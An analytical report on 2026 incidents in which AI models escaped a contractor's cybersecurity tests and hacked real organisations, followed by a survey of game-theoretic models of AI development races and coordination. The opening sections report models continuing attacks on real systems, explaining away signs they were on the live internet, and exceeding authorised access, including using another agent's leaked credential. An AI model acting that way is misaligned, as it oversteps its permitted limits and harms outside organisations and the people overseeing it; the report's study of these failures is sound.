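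In 2026, models from four competing developers got out of Irregular's tests and into real organisations' systems. These cases came to light after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a different isolated test, in which Irregular was not involved, and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic started to review its own tests two days later. It announced the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and OpenAI (2026) published an account of its own case in Irregular's tests the following week. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported that Meta had confirmed its case. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported that Google had too, but only after the Wall Street Journal had broken the story.

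| Developer | Date of disclosure | Outsiders affected in Irregular's tests | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July, with a further incident in September | Three organisations, plus unnamed third parties in the further incident | A misunderstanding with Irregular and, from September, the models' own behaviour |
| OpenAI | 4 August | One website | A misconfigured test environment |
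| Meta | Early August | At least one | A misconfigured test environment |
| Google | 18 September | Three companies | A problem in testing that the contractor has since changed |

Adding up the third column would not give a reliable total, because some of the developers may be counting the same victim. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company unknowingly gave a fictional target the same name as a real web domain, and that models from several customers attacked that domain.

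The companies agree that the tests should have had no internet access, that someone had left it open, and that the models reached real systems through it. They disagree about how far the problem extended. Irregular attributes it to a single test scenario, while Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario in each of its first three incidents. Irregular declined to tell Martin whether other clients were affected, and security experts complained that its August account left important questions unanswered, as reported in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. An unnamed source alleged to Sabin that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which is consistent with Anthropic's own mention of a misunderstanding.

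It is also unclear how much blame the models deserve. According to Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, Google said that its model stopped when it realised the companies were real, and that this was not a case of misalignment. In July, Anthropic similarly considered its own incidents closer to an operational failure. By September, however, it had concluded that its models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. On this view, the open connection made the harm possible, but a better-behaved model would have stopped.

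### What the competitors had in common

Each developer could reasonably have thought that hiring an outside specialist would make its testing safer. But all four hired the same specialist, so its mistake became a lapse at all of them. This is the kind of correlation that makes $p^n$ misleading, and a developer could not easily have foreseen it by examining its own safety work. A regulator that counted four developers with four testing programmes would have overestimated the number of independent checks.

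Time pressure may have been another shared cause. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure in Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. These deadlines probably came from developers' release schedules. If so, competition among developers also made their contractor less careful.

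The checks on the contractor were weak as well. Anthropic did not find its earliest incident, which happened in January, until August. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the open connection before the July review, and the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach that month had not noticed the intrusions either. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, concluded that Anthropic found the hacks because it started looking, and that nobody knows how common they are (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*).

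Sharing a contractor did have the advantage that one developer's report could alert the others. Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers before the end of the month. If each developer had used a separate contractor with a separate fault, each would have had to discover its own fault.

Irregular was not the only common factor. On 25 July, AISI started a test in which it deliberately gave models internet access to download tools. It recorded 19 events in which models went beyond what it had authorised. Two involved an OpenAI model, and the rest involved a model from another developer, which Martin identifies as Anthropic. In one event, OpenAI's model used an access credential that the other developer's agent had left in public. As with a bomb in a transferred bag, one company's lapse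 gave a competitor's system the means to do something it shouldn't.

Competitors still share evaluators. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, and OpenAI has since named it as one of four outside assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A good evaluator can use what it learns at one company to assess another, but it may also miss the same problems at both. Hiring four assessors should reduce that risk if they do not all rely on the same methods.

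### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political philosopher Dennis Thompson named "the problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. He argued for judging individuals by what they contributed and by whether ignorance or compulsion excused them, rather than simply blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone.

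Irregular's tests present the same difficulty. Irregular picked a company name that belonged to somebody else. The test environment had an open internet connection, but Anthropic told its models they had no internet access and set no limits on where they could look. Neither company monitored the tests closely enough, and most of the models carried on when they should have stopped. Each of these mistakes contributed, but each looks minor or excusable alone. Anthropic responded well by planning its repairs as if it were entirely responsible, but nothing obliged it to. When Martin asked whether any victims were considering legal action, none of the companies answered.

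Divided responsibility also weakens the incentive to take care. Suppose an accident is certain to cause 100 million dollars in damage unless one of five companies spends 30 million to prevent it. If a court would split the bill equally, each company expects to pay 20 million, so none spends 30 million on prevention. They could solve this by agreeing in advance that one of them will bear the whole loss, or by sharing the cost of prevention. Such contracts are common between businesses, but they are much less likely to cover harm to strangers, who may never find out which company to sue.

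Brown proposes giving each actor distinct duties that match what it can do. In the X-ray example, the hospital would have to report the error, the tool's maker to trace it, and the voice company to fix it. This makes a lapse easier to identify, but it does not reduce the number of firms that have to do their part.

### Discipline along the chain

Defenders of market-led governance can reply that the connections that spread danger also let companies press each other to be careful. A large buyer can refuse to deal with careless suppliers, and a cloud provider can drop careless customers. Suppliers would then take care because they want the contract, which is ordinary self-interest rather than over-performance. In the airline example, a customer with enough business to make three airlines screen would get the other seven to screen as well.

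Some buyers and suppliers already require the organizations they deal with to meet certain standards. According to Brown, the US government restricted its purchases of critical software to products that comply with federal security standards. Apple told reporters that it had removed more than 150 smelters and refineries from its supply chain since 2009 for failing to meet its requirements. Amazon's cloud business stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, saying Parler was not removing posts that encouraged violence. In AI, Anthropic has set conditions that outside partners must meet before they can run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

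These cases also show the limits of private discipline. Parler was back online with another host about a month later. Supplier codes and audits did not keep illegal gold out of the electronics trade. Brown describes a 2021 Brazilian police investigation which found that companies had taken gold from the land of the Kayapó, an indigenous people, and that some of it may have ended up in phones and games consoles. Excluding a bad supplier protects the buyer's reputation, but it protects the public only if the supplier can't find other buyers.

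Chips and cloud computing are more promising, because developers of large models have few places to buy them. Brown notes that the cloud market is concentrated, which worries competition authorities but gives the sellers power over their customers. The sellers have not clearly agreed to use that power for safety. Nvidia, the leading AI chip maker, signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026 together with five developers. As Infosecurity Magazine describes it, the accord calls for companies that train and deploy frontier models to adopt internal controls and hire outside auditors. It does not call for Nvidia to withhold chips from companies that refuse.

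If the largest buyers and sellers did use their power, far fewer companies would need to over-perform. A plan could then rely on perhaps a dozen firms that others cannot do without, rather than on thousands. But those firms would have to accept losing business and check what their partners were doing. Irregular's customers included four of the world's richest AI developers, all with good reason to want their tests sealed off, and none of them reported noticing the open connection until Anthropic went looking for it.

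## Why competing developers may choose speed over safety

Irregular's customers may have cared about safety even if they caused its tight deadlines, because competition can make a company hurry when it wants to be careful. The simplest example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player has a good reason to make a choice that leaves both worse off if both make it.

Suppose two companies compete for a market worth 100 million dollars in profit. If they work at the same pace, each can expect half. If only one hurries, it can expect 80 million and its careful rival 20 million. But each company that hurries makes an accident more likely, which costs both companies 20 million on average.

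| Expected profit (millions of dollars) | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 50, B 50 | A 0, B 60 |
| **A hurries** | A 60, B 0 | A 10, B 10 |

Whatever B does, A earns 10 million more by hurrying, and the same is true of B. Both therefore hurry, and each ends up with 10 million when it could have had 50 million if both had been careful. Trusting each other could get them out of an assurance problem, but not this one, because A would hurry even if it were certain that B would be careful. The ten firms that could each save money by cutting their safety budgets from 30 to 20 million were in the same position.

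The dilemma depends on the numbers. Suppose one hasty company is enough to cost both companies 40 million, and a second adds nothing to the loss. A would then earn 40 million by hurrying while B was careful, which is less than the 50 million it would earn by being careful too. Two companies that trusted each other would both be careful. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects the comparison between AI development and the dilemma altogether. Several economists and philosophers have built more detailed models that show more clearly which assumptions lead companies to race.

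### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. In the model, $n$ teams each try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ finishes first, so choosing more safety slows a team down.

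The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival builds a working AI, a team gets $1 - e$, where $e$ is its "enmity" towards the rival. If $e = 0$, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if $e = 1$, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Beating an equally safe rival is worth $es$ more than losing to it, so the team gains $\varepsilon es/\mu$. The cut also has a cost. The team would have won $1/n$ of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. The gain and the cost balance when

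$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

and if this comes to more than 1, every team chooses full safety.

Teams take less care when there are more of them, because a team that rarely wins loses little by making its wins more dangerous. They also take less care when enmity is higher. A larger $\mu$ makes them safer, because differences in ability then decide most races and cutting corners seldom changes the result. With $\mu = 1$, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give the following chances of disaster:

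| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Enmity makes a large difference, especially when there are only two teams. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states, a state that is behind similarly holds back from a risky technology under some conditions if the rivalry is moderate.

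Companies could lower their enmity by agreeing to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such an agreement to the model. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capabilities, and each promises to give half of any winnings to good causes. If each regards such a donation as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, their effective enmity falls to 0.625 and the chance of disaster falls from 67 to 49 per cent. Each team's expected payoff rises from 0.17 to 0.28, so both would want to sign. But the teams must trust the winner to pay. Bova and colleagues also suggest that the promise take effect only if every competitor signs, which would let one company block it.

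### What rivals know about one another

In the table, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. Armstrong and colleagues call this result surprising, since people usually expect openness to reduce the danger of a race. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks with safety, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. For two bitter rivals with $\mu = 2$, the chance of disaster is zero if they know nothing, 33 per cent if each knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if each knows both teams' capabilities.

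In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model two states competing to build a dangerous military technology, where the state that is ahead can still lose. A number $m$, which they call decisiveness, sets how much a lead matters. A state with a lead of 0.1 has about a 52 per cent chance of winning if $m$ is 1, and a 65 per cent chance if $m$ is 6.

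Learning about a rival's capabilities can make a state either more or less careful. Two states that discover they are far apart have less reason to cut corners, because doing so would probably not change the winner. Two states that discover they are close have a strong reason to cut corners, but only if a small lead is likely to decide the race. In one worked example, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of both states' capabilities is riskier than private knowledge when $m$ is above 6, and safer when it is below 6.

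Secrecy can therefore start a race that accurate information would have prevented. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of long-range missiles in the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's arsenal, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States hurried to build its own missiles. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

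AI developers publish their test scores and often release models within days of one another, so they know their models are close in capability. Whether this makes them less careful depends on how decisive a small lead is. Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that this is hard to measure. If customers can easily switch to a better model next month, a lead is worth less than in a race that ends when somebody wins.

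Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a version of their model in which the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's. When enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own capability, each chooses 45 per cent less safety than it would if only the winner's precautions mattered. This is because half of the benefit of a state's precautions comes when it loses, and it places little value on a future that its rival controls. This version is closer to commercial AI, where people use several companies' models at the same time and any of them could cause an accident.

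### More firms, and racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), focuses on the number of competitors. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of mental work. In the model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

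When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first firm to build AGI successfully would earn 100 billion dollars, but there is a 40 per cent chance of a catastrophe instead, which would cost every firm 50 billion, even those that had dropped out. With $N$ equal firms, each firm's expected payoff is $60/N - 20$ billion dollars. Each expects to gain 10 billion if there are two firms, break even if there are three and lose 8 billion if there are five. But a firm that left a race of five would expect to lose 20 billion, because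 the other four would carry on without it. All five would be better off if nobody built AGI, but none gains by stopping alone. In the full model, the risk also rises as firms join, which makes their position worse.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which a larger catastrophe does not deter anyone from deploying early. The catastrophe lowers every player's payoff, but the loss cancels out when a player decides when to deploy. This assumption is extreme, because a developer that expected its own haste to cause the disaster would have a reason to wait.

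Bueno de Mesquita concludes that a company may sincerely want rules for the whole industry while spending billions on the race, because a common rule would free it from having to match its rivals. The working paper also finds that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI safer, because they can put more into both speed and safety. Governments that restrict computing power to slow firms down could therefore make AGI less safe when there are few firms.

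Fewer competitors do not always make a race safer, though. Polborn (2025) found nearly the opposite in an earlier model, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In this model, players choose how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make it more powerful, and the player with the loosest restrictions determines the chance of catastrophe for everyone. Any player that is stricter than that gives up power without making anyone safer, so all players choose the same restrictions in every stable outcome. The player that most wants to win determines how strict these can be.

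In the simplest version of Polborn's contest, players are most tempted to loosen restrictions when there are only two of them. With two equal players, making one's technology 1 per cent stronger raises the chance of winning by about 0.25 percentage points, compared with only 0.09 points with ten. A new player adds no danger unless its restrictions are looser than the others', and players don't have to divide a fixed budget. These features help explain why the result differs from the working paper's. In both models, fierce competition is enough to make firms reckless. If small advantages are decisive enough, Polborn's players drop all restrictions even when they value winning far less than they fear catastrophe.

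Ball's reply that only a few firms build frontier models is weaker than it first seems, because a close race between two or three firms may give each a very strong reason to hurry.

### The price of a month's delay

These models do little to show how large the effect might be. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives illustrative estimates in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The model covers a "takeoff period", from when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each devote a fixed 5 per cent of their computing power to safety research and choose how to divide the rest between making models more capable and serving customers.

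A catastrophe at one lab destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, each lab keeps its own business, and one also wins a large commercial prize. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning the prize but gives safety researchers less time to learn how to make powerful systems safe.

Let $V$ be the value of a month, roughly the percentage by which the chance of avoiding a catastrophe rises if all the labs arrive one month later. If $V$ is 8.3 per cent, a month's delay raises a 25 per cent chance to about 27 per cent.

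A common rule that delays every lab by a month does not change anyone's chance of winning the prize. The labs lose only $r$, the monthly discount rate, because they wait longer for their money. They accept the delay if $V \ge r$.

A lab that slows down alone gets less for its trouble. If there are $N$ labs, its own system creates only $1/N$ of the risk, so its delay improves the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by only $V/N$. It still loses $r$, and it also gives up some of its chance at the prize. That second loss is $\kappa(N-1)\pi/N$, where $\kappa$ measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early and $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The lab accepts the delay only if

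$$\frac{V}{N} \ge r + \frac{\kappa(N-1)\pi}{N}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad V \ge Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

Gan sets $N = 3$, $r = 0.25$ per cent, $\kappa = 0.075$ and $\pi = 0.5$. A month's delay then costs the lab 2.75 per cent of its value, with 0.25 per cent from waiting and 2.5 per cent from the lost chance at the prize. Because the lab counts only a third of the safety gained from its delay, it will wait only if that safety is worth three times the loss, or about 8.3 per cent. Under a common rule, the safety would have to be worth only 0.25 per cent.

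As the labs slow down, there is less risk left for a further month to remove, so $V$ falls. Racing labs stop slowing down when it reaches 8.3 per cent, while labs under a common rule continue until it reaches 0.25 per cent. These are some of the results:

| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
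| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

This table shows how much a common rule might help if developers were racing as dangerously as the model assumes. It is not a forecast, and the model cannot show that they are, because its inputs are assumed. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chooses $\kappa$ so that three racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability.

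If the race carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the common rule still reduces that chance to about 4 per cent, but a racing lab would accept a month's delay worth 1.7 per cent. If takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of $\kappa$ produces the race that Gan assumes. The paper is a preprint, and Gan used Anthropic's Claude for much of the algebra and code, then checked the output.

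The common rule is extreme, because it nearly halts capability research for almost six years. A government that could delay the labs by only a year would achieve less than half of the rule's reduction in risk. The rule also maximises the labs' value to their owners without counting harm to everyone else, so the best pace for society could be even slower.

Both the prize and the shared risk make the labs race, and each strengthens the other's effect. When Gan removes the prize first, this closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. When Gan first makes each lab count all the risk it creates, removing the prize closes only 39 per cent of the original gap. The average of the two figures is 65 per cent, or 44 per cent in the version with a lower risk. Because the prize's share depends on the order of removal, citing only the 91 per cent figure would be misleading.

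### One careful lab, or three careful audits

In Gan's model, if one lab voluntarily cuts its capability research to the common rule's 0.06 per cent, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This is a large improvement, but only 27 per cent of what the same cut would achieve if it were binding on all three labs. If the lab cuts its research to 10 per cent instead, its rivals hardly respond, and the chance of catastrophe is 68 per cent.

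Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a company that goes first. In their model, if it can convincingly commit to a slower, safer path, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, though, labs would not voluntarily keep to the common rule's pace, because any of them could gain by speeding up again.

More safety work would also help, but the labs would undo part of the benefit by racing faster. If Gan raises the share of computing power that every lab spends on safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs spend the other 75 per cent on capability and leave nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54 per cent, but it would be 4 per cent with the same safety share and a common rule. Making safety research more productive has a similar effect, and faster racing cancels between a quarter and a third of the gain.

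For this reason, Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026 to do little to slow the race. The accord calls for controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so each lab would gain as much as before by going faster. Gan accepts that audits could reduce risk by getting labs to do more safety work, but does not try to measure how well the audits would function.

Complete openness would work better in the model. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, labs publish after delays and keep some research private. Publishing everything would also give dangerous knowledge to people outside the race, the same weakest-link problem that arises when a company releases model weights.

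### How people behave in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested some of these ideas on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Paired participants repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. But the more often players chose Unsafe, the more likely they were to suffer a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds, after which every further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

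Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was higher, and that players' general attitude to risk would help predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. Players in the 60 and 90 per cent groups chose Unsafe about equally often.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people from 172 pairs. The clearest pattern was that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if their rival had just chosen it. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later.

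The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimates imply that a lead slightly increased those odds. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm them.

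The results are also hard to apply to companies. The setback in the game hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI accident can hurt competitors and the public, so companies might be more reckless than the players. They might also be less reckless, because they have lawyers, worried employees and time to think. Every group in the experiment was racing, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe behaviour came from competition. It does make it more plausible that one company's shortcut encourages another's, as the models assume.

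### Does safety have to cost speed?

A reasonable objection to all these models is that they assume what they are supposed to explain. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from a team's score. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give firms a limited budget, so firms cannot spend the same money on both safety and speed. If safety did not slow developers down, competition would give them no reason to neglect it.

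Customers may reward developers for some kinds of safety. For example, a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell. Some safety work also prevents delays, since a company that catches a fault early does not have to withdraw its product later. We learn little about this work from models of competition between developers, because companies would do it anyway.

Gan's model partly answers the objection, because in it a delay can either reduce or increase the danger. Another month gives researchers time to learn but also prolongs the world's exposure to systems that are already dangerous. In the three-lab race, the benefit of the extra knowledge is about 10.8 per cent and the harm from the extra exposure is 2.6 per cent, for a net benefit of roughly 8.3 per cent after rounding. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, a delay would only add to the danger,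 and even a common rule would not slow them down.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much developers can learn by waiting. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race leaves researchers less time to study systems at each level of capability. It adds that tests of dangerous capabilities lose much of their value if competitive pressure stops a developer from acting on the results. But researchers may learn more from a powerful system than from a weak one, so some of the waiting might achieve little. Gan leaves this possibility out of the main calculations by assuming that safety research is equally productive throughout.

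Delay is hardest to avoid in testing before release. Irregular could have run its simulations for another week, but its customers would have had to wait another week for the results without knowing whether their rivals would wait too.

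## When restraint can hold without a regulator

Irregular's customers might each have been willing to wait if they had been sure their rivals would. Companies in that position need to trust one another, but they don't need a regulator to stop them hurrying. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, or stag hunt, and distinguish it from a prisoner's dilemma, in which trust would not be enough. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, but only if each trusts the other not to run off after a hare, which one hunter can catch alone.

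### How dangerous a race has to be

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to build a very powerful AI system. If neither does, each gets 0. If only one does, there is a probability $p$ of a disaster, in which each company loses $|D|$. Otherwise the builder gets $W$ and its rival gets $L$, which is less than $W$. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first, and only the first system matters.

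A company that expects its rival to hold back gets 0 by doing the same. If it builds, it can expect $(1-p)W - p|D|$. This is negative, so neither company gains by breaking ranks, when

$$p > \frac{W}{W+|D|}.$$

If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint is stable once the chance of disaster exceeds 10 per cent. If a disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. The table shows the companies' expected payoffs when $W$ is 1, $L$ is −1, the payoff from a disaster is −9 and $p$ is 20 per cent.

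| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 0, B 0 | A −2.6, B −1.0 |
| **A builds** | A −1.0, B −2.6 | A −1.8, B −1.8 |

This is a stag hunt. Each company wants to hold back if the other does, and to build if the other builds. If $p$ were only 5 per cent, building alone would be worth 0.5, and the companies would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

The threshold does not depend on $L$, so a company's fear of what a rival would do if it won cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But that fear does raise the level of trust the company needs. In the table, A should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 44 per cent chance that B will. If losing to B were five times as bad, A would need to be 71 per cent sure. A company also needs more trust when the danger is just above the threshold. With the original payoffs and a 12 per cent chance of disaster, A would need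 to be 81 per cent sure.

These results assume, among other things, that the companies take the full harm of a disaster into account. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so if a disaster would wipe out a firm that victory would double in value, $|D|$ equals $W$ and the threshold rises to 50 per cent. Its managers may also fear for their own lives and families, which would lower the threshold again. The results also assume that the companies agree about the danger. If one puts it at 5 per cent, that company will build regardless of what the other does, so the most optimistic company decides the outcome, as with the publication of model weights.

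The assumption that only the first system matters makes restraint look harder than it may be. Suppose instead that each system has its own 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If both companies build, each has an expected payoff of −3.24, which is worse than the −2.6 it would get by holding back while its rival built. Each should therefore hold back whatever the other does. With these payoffs, that is true whenever each system's chance of causing a disaster is above about 11 per cent, and the companies would then not need to trust each other.

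### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Real developers can slow down, see what their rivals do and speed up again, rather than choosing once whether to build. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change their development speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits.

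Until then, a firm with capability $A_i$ and a rival with capability $A_j$ earns profits at the rate

$$e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j},$$

where $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. A firm's own progress raises its profits, and its rival's progress lowers them by less.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In "racing", both firms always go at full speed. In "pacing", once the two firms have reached the threshold together, they move along it at speed $g$. If one is ahead, the other catches up at full speed, and the leader chooses when to stop and wait.

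Let $\lambda$ be the danger of racing, expressed as a constant rate. The firms' behaviour then depends on two limits:

| Danger of racing | Which patterns are equilibria |
|---|---|
| $\lambda < (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Only racing |
| Between the two limits | Racing and pacing |
| $\lambda > (1-g)\alpha$ | Only pacing |

Suppose a year of full-speed work raises a firm's own profits by about 20 per cent and lowers its rival's by about 10 per cent, and the threshold moves at half of full speed. If both firms race, each gains about 10 per cent a year. If both pace, they give up half of that, so they should prefer pacing when racing carries a danger of more than 5 per cent a year. A firm that slows down alone gives up half of its own 20 per cent gain, because its rival's progress hurts it either way. It therefore still makes sense to race against a racing rival until the danger reaches 10 per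 cent a year.

Between 5 and 10 per cent, the firms are in something like a stag hunt. Both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down if the other is determined to race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that paces until such a rival catches up, then races, gets a payoff about 1.5 per cent lower than if it had raced throughout. Above 10 per cent, a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did, so perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium.

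Faster safety progress makes pacing easier because the firms have less growth to give up. If the threshold moved at 80 per cent of full speed, the limits in the example would fall from 5 and 10 per cent to 2 and 4 per cent. Faster progress also makes racing less dangerous, which weakens the incentive to pace, but Fudenberg and Koh show that the first effect is at least as strong under their assumptions. When the danger grows as firms move further beyond the threshold, patient firms are more likely to pace because they care more about the later, more dangerous stages of a race.

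However, pacing may be out of reach if the firms start too far beyond the threshold. The leader would then face danger during a long wait for safety to catch up, and may prefer to keep racing. Even when pacing and racing are both equilibria, the model does not determine which one the firms will choose.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

Pacing can hold because each firm knows that if it breaks away, the other will start racing too. That threat is weaker if a firm can hide its progress. In another version of the model, a firm deploys each advance after a delay $L$, and its rival sees the advance only then. A firm can therefore race in secret for a time $L$ and build a lead of $L(1-g)$, which its rival cannot close if both then race.

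In the first example, with a discount rate of 12 per cent and a danger of 6 per cent a year, pacing can survive a delay of up to three years. If the danger is 5.2 per cent, barely above the lower limit, pacing can survive a delay of only about seven months. These delays would be a tenth as long if profits, the danger and the discount rate all moved ten times as fast, which might be closer to the speed of the AI business. When the danger is above the upper limit, pacing can survive any delay.

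Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps through an outside evaluator such as METR working inside each company. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), covers races in which a firm that stops cannot start again. When the danger is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. If they can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, where each keeps racing in the hope that the other will stop first.

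The main limitation of both papers is that they model only two firms. Adding firms would not necessarily change the limits. If ten identical firms could watch one another perfectly, and each one's profits depended on its rivals' average capability, each would still prefer pacing together to racing together above the same 5 per cent. But any one of the ten could start the race. If each firm had a 5 per cent chance per year of breaking ranks, or of appearing to, and the others responded by racing permanently, restraint would last about ten years on average between two firms and about two and a half years among ten.

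A leader's pause also achieves less when several rivals are close behind, because the nearest one soon takes the lead. This fits Gan's finding that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

### What happens in larger groups

Economists have tested how group size affects trust in games where the lowest contribution matters most. The best-known experiments are in van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Each player chose a number from 1 to 7 without knowing the others' choices. Each player's payoff depended on their own number and the lowest number in the group.

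The game is easiest to follow with the slightly different payoffs in Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006). Each player earns 90 cents if everyone chooses 7 and 30 cents if everyone chooses 1. A player who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 loses 30 cents. It is an equilibrium for all the players to choose the same number, whichever it is, and they all prefer the equilibrium at 7.

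If 1 and 7 were the only choices, a player should choose 7 only if there were at least a 50 per cent chance that everybody else would. The player would need to be 50 per cent sure of one partner in a pair, but 95 per cent sure of each of the other 14 players in a group of 15.

In the original experiments, 12 of 14 fixed pairs settled on 7. There were also seven groups of 14 to 16 people, and in all of them the lowest choice was 1 in every round after the third. Weber combined these results with those of later experiments:

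| Players in the group | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 in the fifth round | Lowest choice was 1 in the fifth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

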